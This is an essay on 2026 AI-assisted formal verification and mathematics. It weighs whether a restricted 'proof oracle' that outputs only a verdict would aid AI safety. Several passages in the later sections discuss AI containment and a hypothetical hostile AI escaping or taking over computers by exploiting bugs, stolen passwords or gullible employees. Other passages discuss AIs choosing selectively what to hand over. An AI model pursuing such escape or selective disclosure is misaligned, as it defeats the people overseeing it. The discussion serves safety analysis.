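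Claude wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The work succeeded after the project moved to the Prove2Me platform (DAPLab at Columbia University, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and the links between them, which an agent can use to decide what to prove next. Claude followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, and a researcher occasionally told it which part to prioritize.

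Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a proof of the same theorem, checked the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that people learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from it, because he was already 99.9 percent sure the proof was sound. For someone that confident in a theorem, a verdict of "proved" carries about 0.0014 bits of information (−log₂ 0.999).

Buzzard is excited about the result because, if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can also check current research as it appears. He expects this to expose incomplete arguments, including those in papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but perhaps never written down.

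Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups has already exposed errors in the published proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, turned a proof of roughly 15,000 pages into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many typographical errors and missing assumptions. The most serious deviation concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found another way around the gap in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

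If somebody had asked an oracle whether the classification was correct, it would have returned 1, and nobody would have learned about the 34 deviations.

### Programs that don't crash

Bob's claim that people rarely know which theorem they want is least convincing for software, because almost everybody wants a program not to crash, whatever its input.

Programmers commonly look for crashes by fuzz testing, which means feeding a program a huge number of generated inputs. This can't cover every possible input the way a proof can. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just 10 bytes, and trying a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

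In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem describe how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests that already existed. Each test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library, and an automatic procedure turned it into a theorem of roughly this form:

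for every input s shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program P ends normally on s.

"Normally" here rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks built into the code) and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proof assistant was Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, puts the total at about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

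Anthropic contrasts this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The seL4 verification required far more effort, but it also proved much more. It shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways, and such a program can still give wrong answers.

The guarantee is also narrower than the phrase "123 verified libraries" may suggest. It covers only the parts of a library that the test program uses, and it relies on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most computers use other kinds of processor, which run differently compiled code.

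Proving more about a program requires a more detailed specification of what it should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. That standard was written long before the proof and described the required behavior in detail. Many programs have no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break implicit rules about how they should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer claim the same refund twice without crashing. Proving the theorem "refunds never exceed the amount paid" would rule this out, but somebody must first think to specify that rule.

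Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this the new bottleneck in *The proof is in the spec*. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but the exercise didn't show that the remaining code was correct, because a proof covers only the chosen model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the refund example suggests they are right.

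### Does safety research lack statements or proofs?

Bob thought finding the right theorem was the hard part, but his evidence came only from MIRI, an institute with an unusually abstract research program.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tries to show that an AI that proves theorems would be useful by listing 20 possible uses related to AI alignment. They include an encryption scheme that resists quantum computers, a program whose effects stay within a limited region, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and a proof of the Collatz conjecture. Another is to acquire $6 million, presumably by solving the six Millennium Prize problems then open, and donate it to alignment work.

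The list assumes a very capable oracle that accepts a problem in ordinary language, formalizes it, proves it and writes a readable summary. It can also answer requests to "find X such that X has property Y". Readers objected that theorem provers normally take a formal statement as input, and that formalizing the problem, which this oracle also does, is the hardest part of the work.

One proposed solution to alignment defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would approve. To turn this into a theorem, somebody would need mathematical definitions of a human, the simulation and approval. One reader doubted that the definition is adequate, because people have finite memories, and people enhanced enough to overcome that limit might no longer share human values.

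Another reader thought that only the chatbot was plausible as a research plan, and that even for the chatbot somebody would first have to formalize "helpful, harmless and honest". This surprised the list's author, who would have guessed that the Collatz conjecture was the easiest to formalize. It is, since it can be stated in one line, but nobody knows whether a proof would help with alignment. The author conceded that only two or three of the uses would be practical with systems built before a technological singularity, and said the list was meant to refute the claim that provers "would not help at all".

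A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could earn one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prizes, but only after formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. An oracle that released only "yes" would not qualify, because there would be no proof to publish.

Still, researchers have known exactly what they wanted in at least one case that matters for safety. The consistency proof for con-leche directly supports the oracle's requirement for a sound verifier. Christiano's encrypted box is secure only if certain calculations are hard, and cryptographers can also state these assumptions precisely but have not proved them.

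Both examples concern tools for containing or checking an AI. The statements still missing are about what the AI should do or which outcomes in the physical world count as safe. Bob's premise therefore holds for the parts of safety research that depend on human values, but fails for some of the parts that resemble ordinary computer science.

### Useful is not the same as decisive

Bob called the oracle useless because he wanted something that would by itself get the world out of danger from AI. He never denied that the oracle would help mathematicians.

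None of the mathematical results of 2026 comes close to that. The Riemann hypothesis has no evident bearing on whether people can control an AI, and Tao's assessment of Navier–Stokes suggests a small effect even on fluid engineering. The same goes for the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved. On this point, these results support Bob's prediction.

The case for usefulness is stronger for verified software. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, and that standard defenses are no longer sufficient. An AI that wanted to escape or take over other computers would probably exploit such bugs too, so proofs that remove them would leave it fewer ways to do so. But a hostile AI could also use a logic bug, a stolen password or a gullible employee. Fischer's 2022 assessment, that proving software correct is feasible but probably not pivotal, still looks right.

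One can also question Bob's standard. If 20 independent measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, together they leave 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of the original risk, although none is decisive. Bob's best reply would be that the measures aren't independent against an intelligent opponent, which can look for the one weakness that all 20 leave open. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the kind of danger. Small improvements add up against accidents, careless developers and moderately capable AIs, but may do little against the superintelligence Bob has in mind.

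### What a restricted machine would have missed

All of these results came from systems that could do much more than produce proofs. The table compares what people received with what they would have learned from a single verdict.

| Result | What the verdict alone gives | What people also received |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The hypothesis is true | A proof whose new ideas mathematicians are now trying to extract |
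| Navier–Stokes and Euler | Smooth flows can blow up | A general strategy and, for Euler, a readable paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Almost nothing new | A large body of number theory in Lean |
| Finite simple groups | The classification is correct | 34 deviations resolved, and a new result in group theory |
| Software libraries | Some programs don't crash | Hundreds of bugs, with fixes |

Some of the freedom these systems had would be compatible with the oracle. Agents can invent lemmas and leave each other notes inside the box, as long as only the verdict comes out. Anthropic also finds that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can test its hypotheses on partial proofs. It could do that in isolation too.

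Human guidance is harder to reproduce. Alpöge's work with Claude took months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He could steer the search only by reading what Claude wrote, which the oracle does not allow.

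The restriction would also have hidden an earlier success. In August 2026, researchers asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved a different theorem about the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct and later formalized in Lean. An oracle would have returned 0 without revealing the new theorem.

A 0 is just as unhelpful when a program has a bug. The theorem "this program never crashes" is false, so the oracle can't prove it and outputs 0, and its owners don't learn why. They could use Fischer's scheme to recover a crashing input bit by bit, but Claude can describe the bug and suggest a repair.

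Bob's worry about AIs that choose what they hand over applies to the repair too. A program that quits as soon as it starts satisfies the no-crash theorem, so the theorem rules out very few bad repairs. Someone still has to read or test the change to confirm that the repaired library does its job.

Most of the results in OpenAI's mathematics papers from October 2026 needed only a single prompt, so months of human guidance are not always necessary. This is closer to the oracle's pattern of one question and one answer. But OpenAI released papers instead of verdicts, and more than half of them had no Lean code. It has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, according to Xena.
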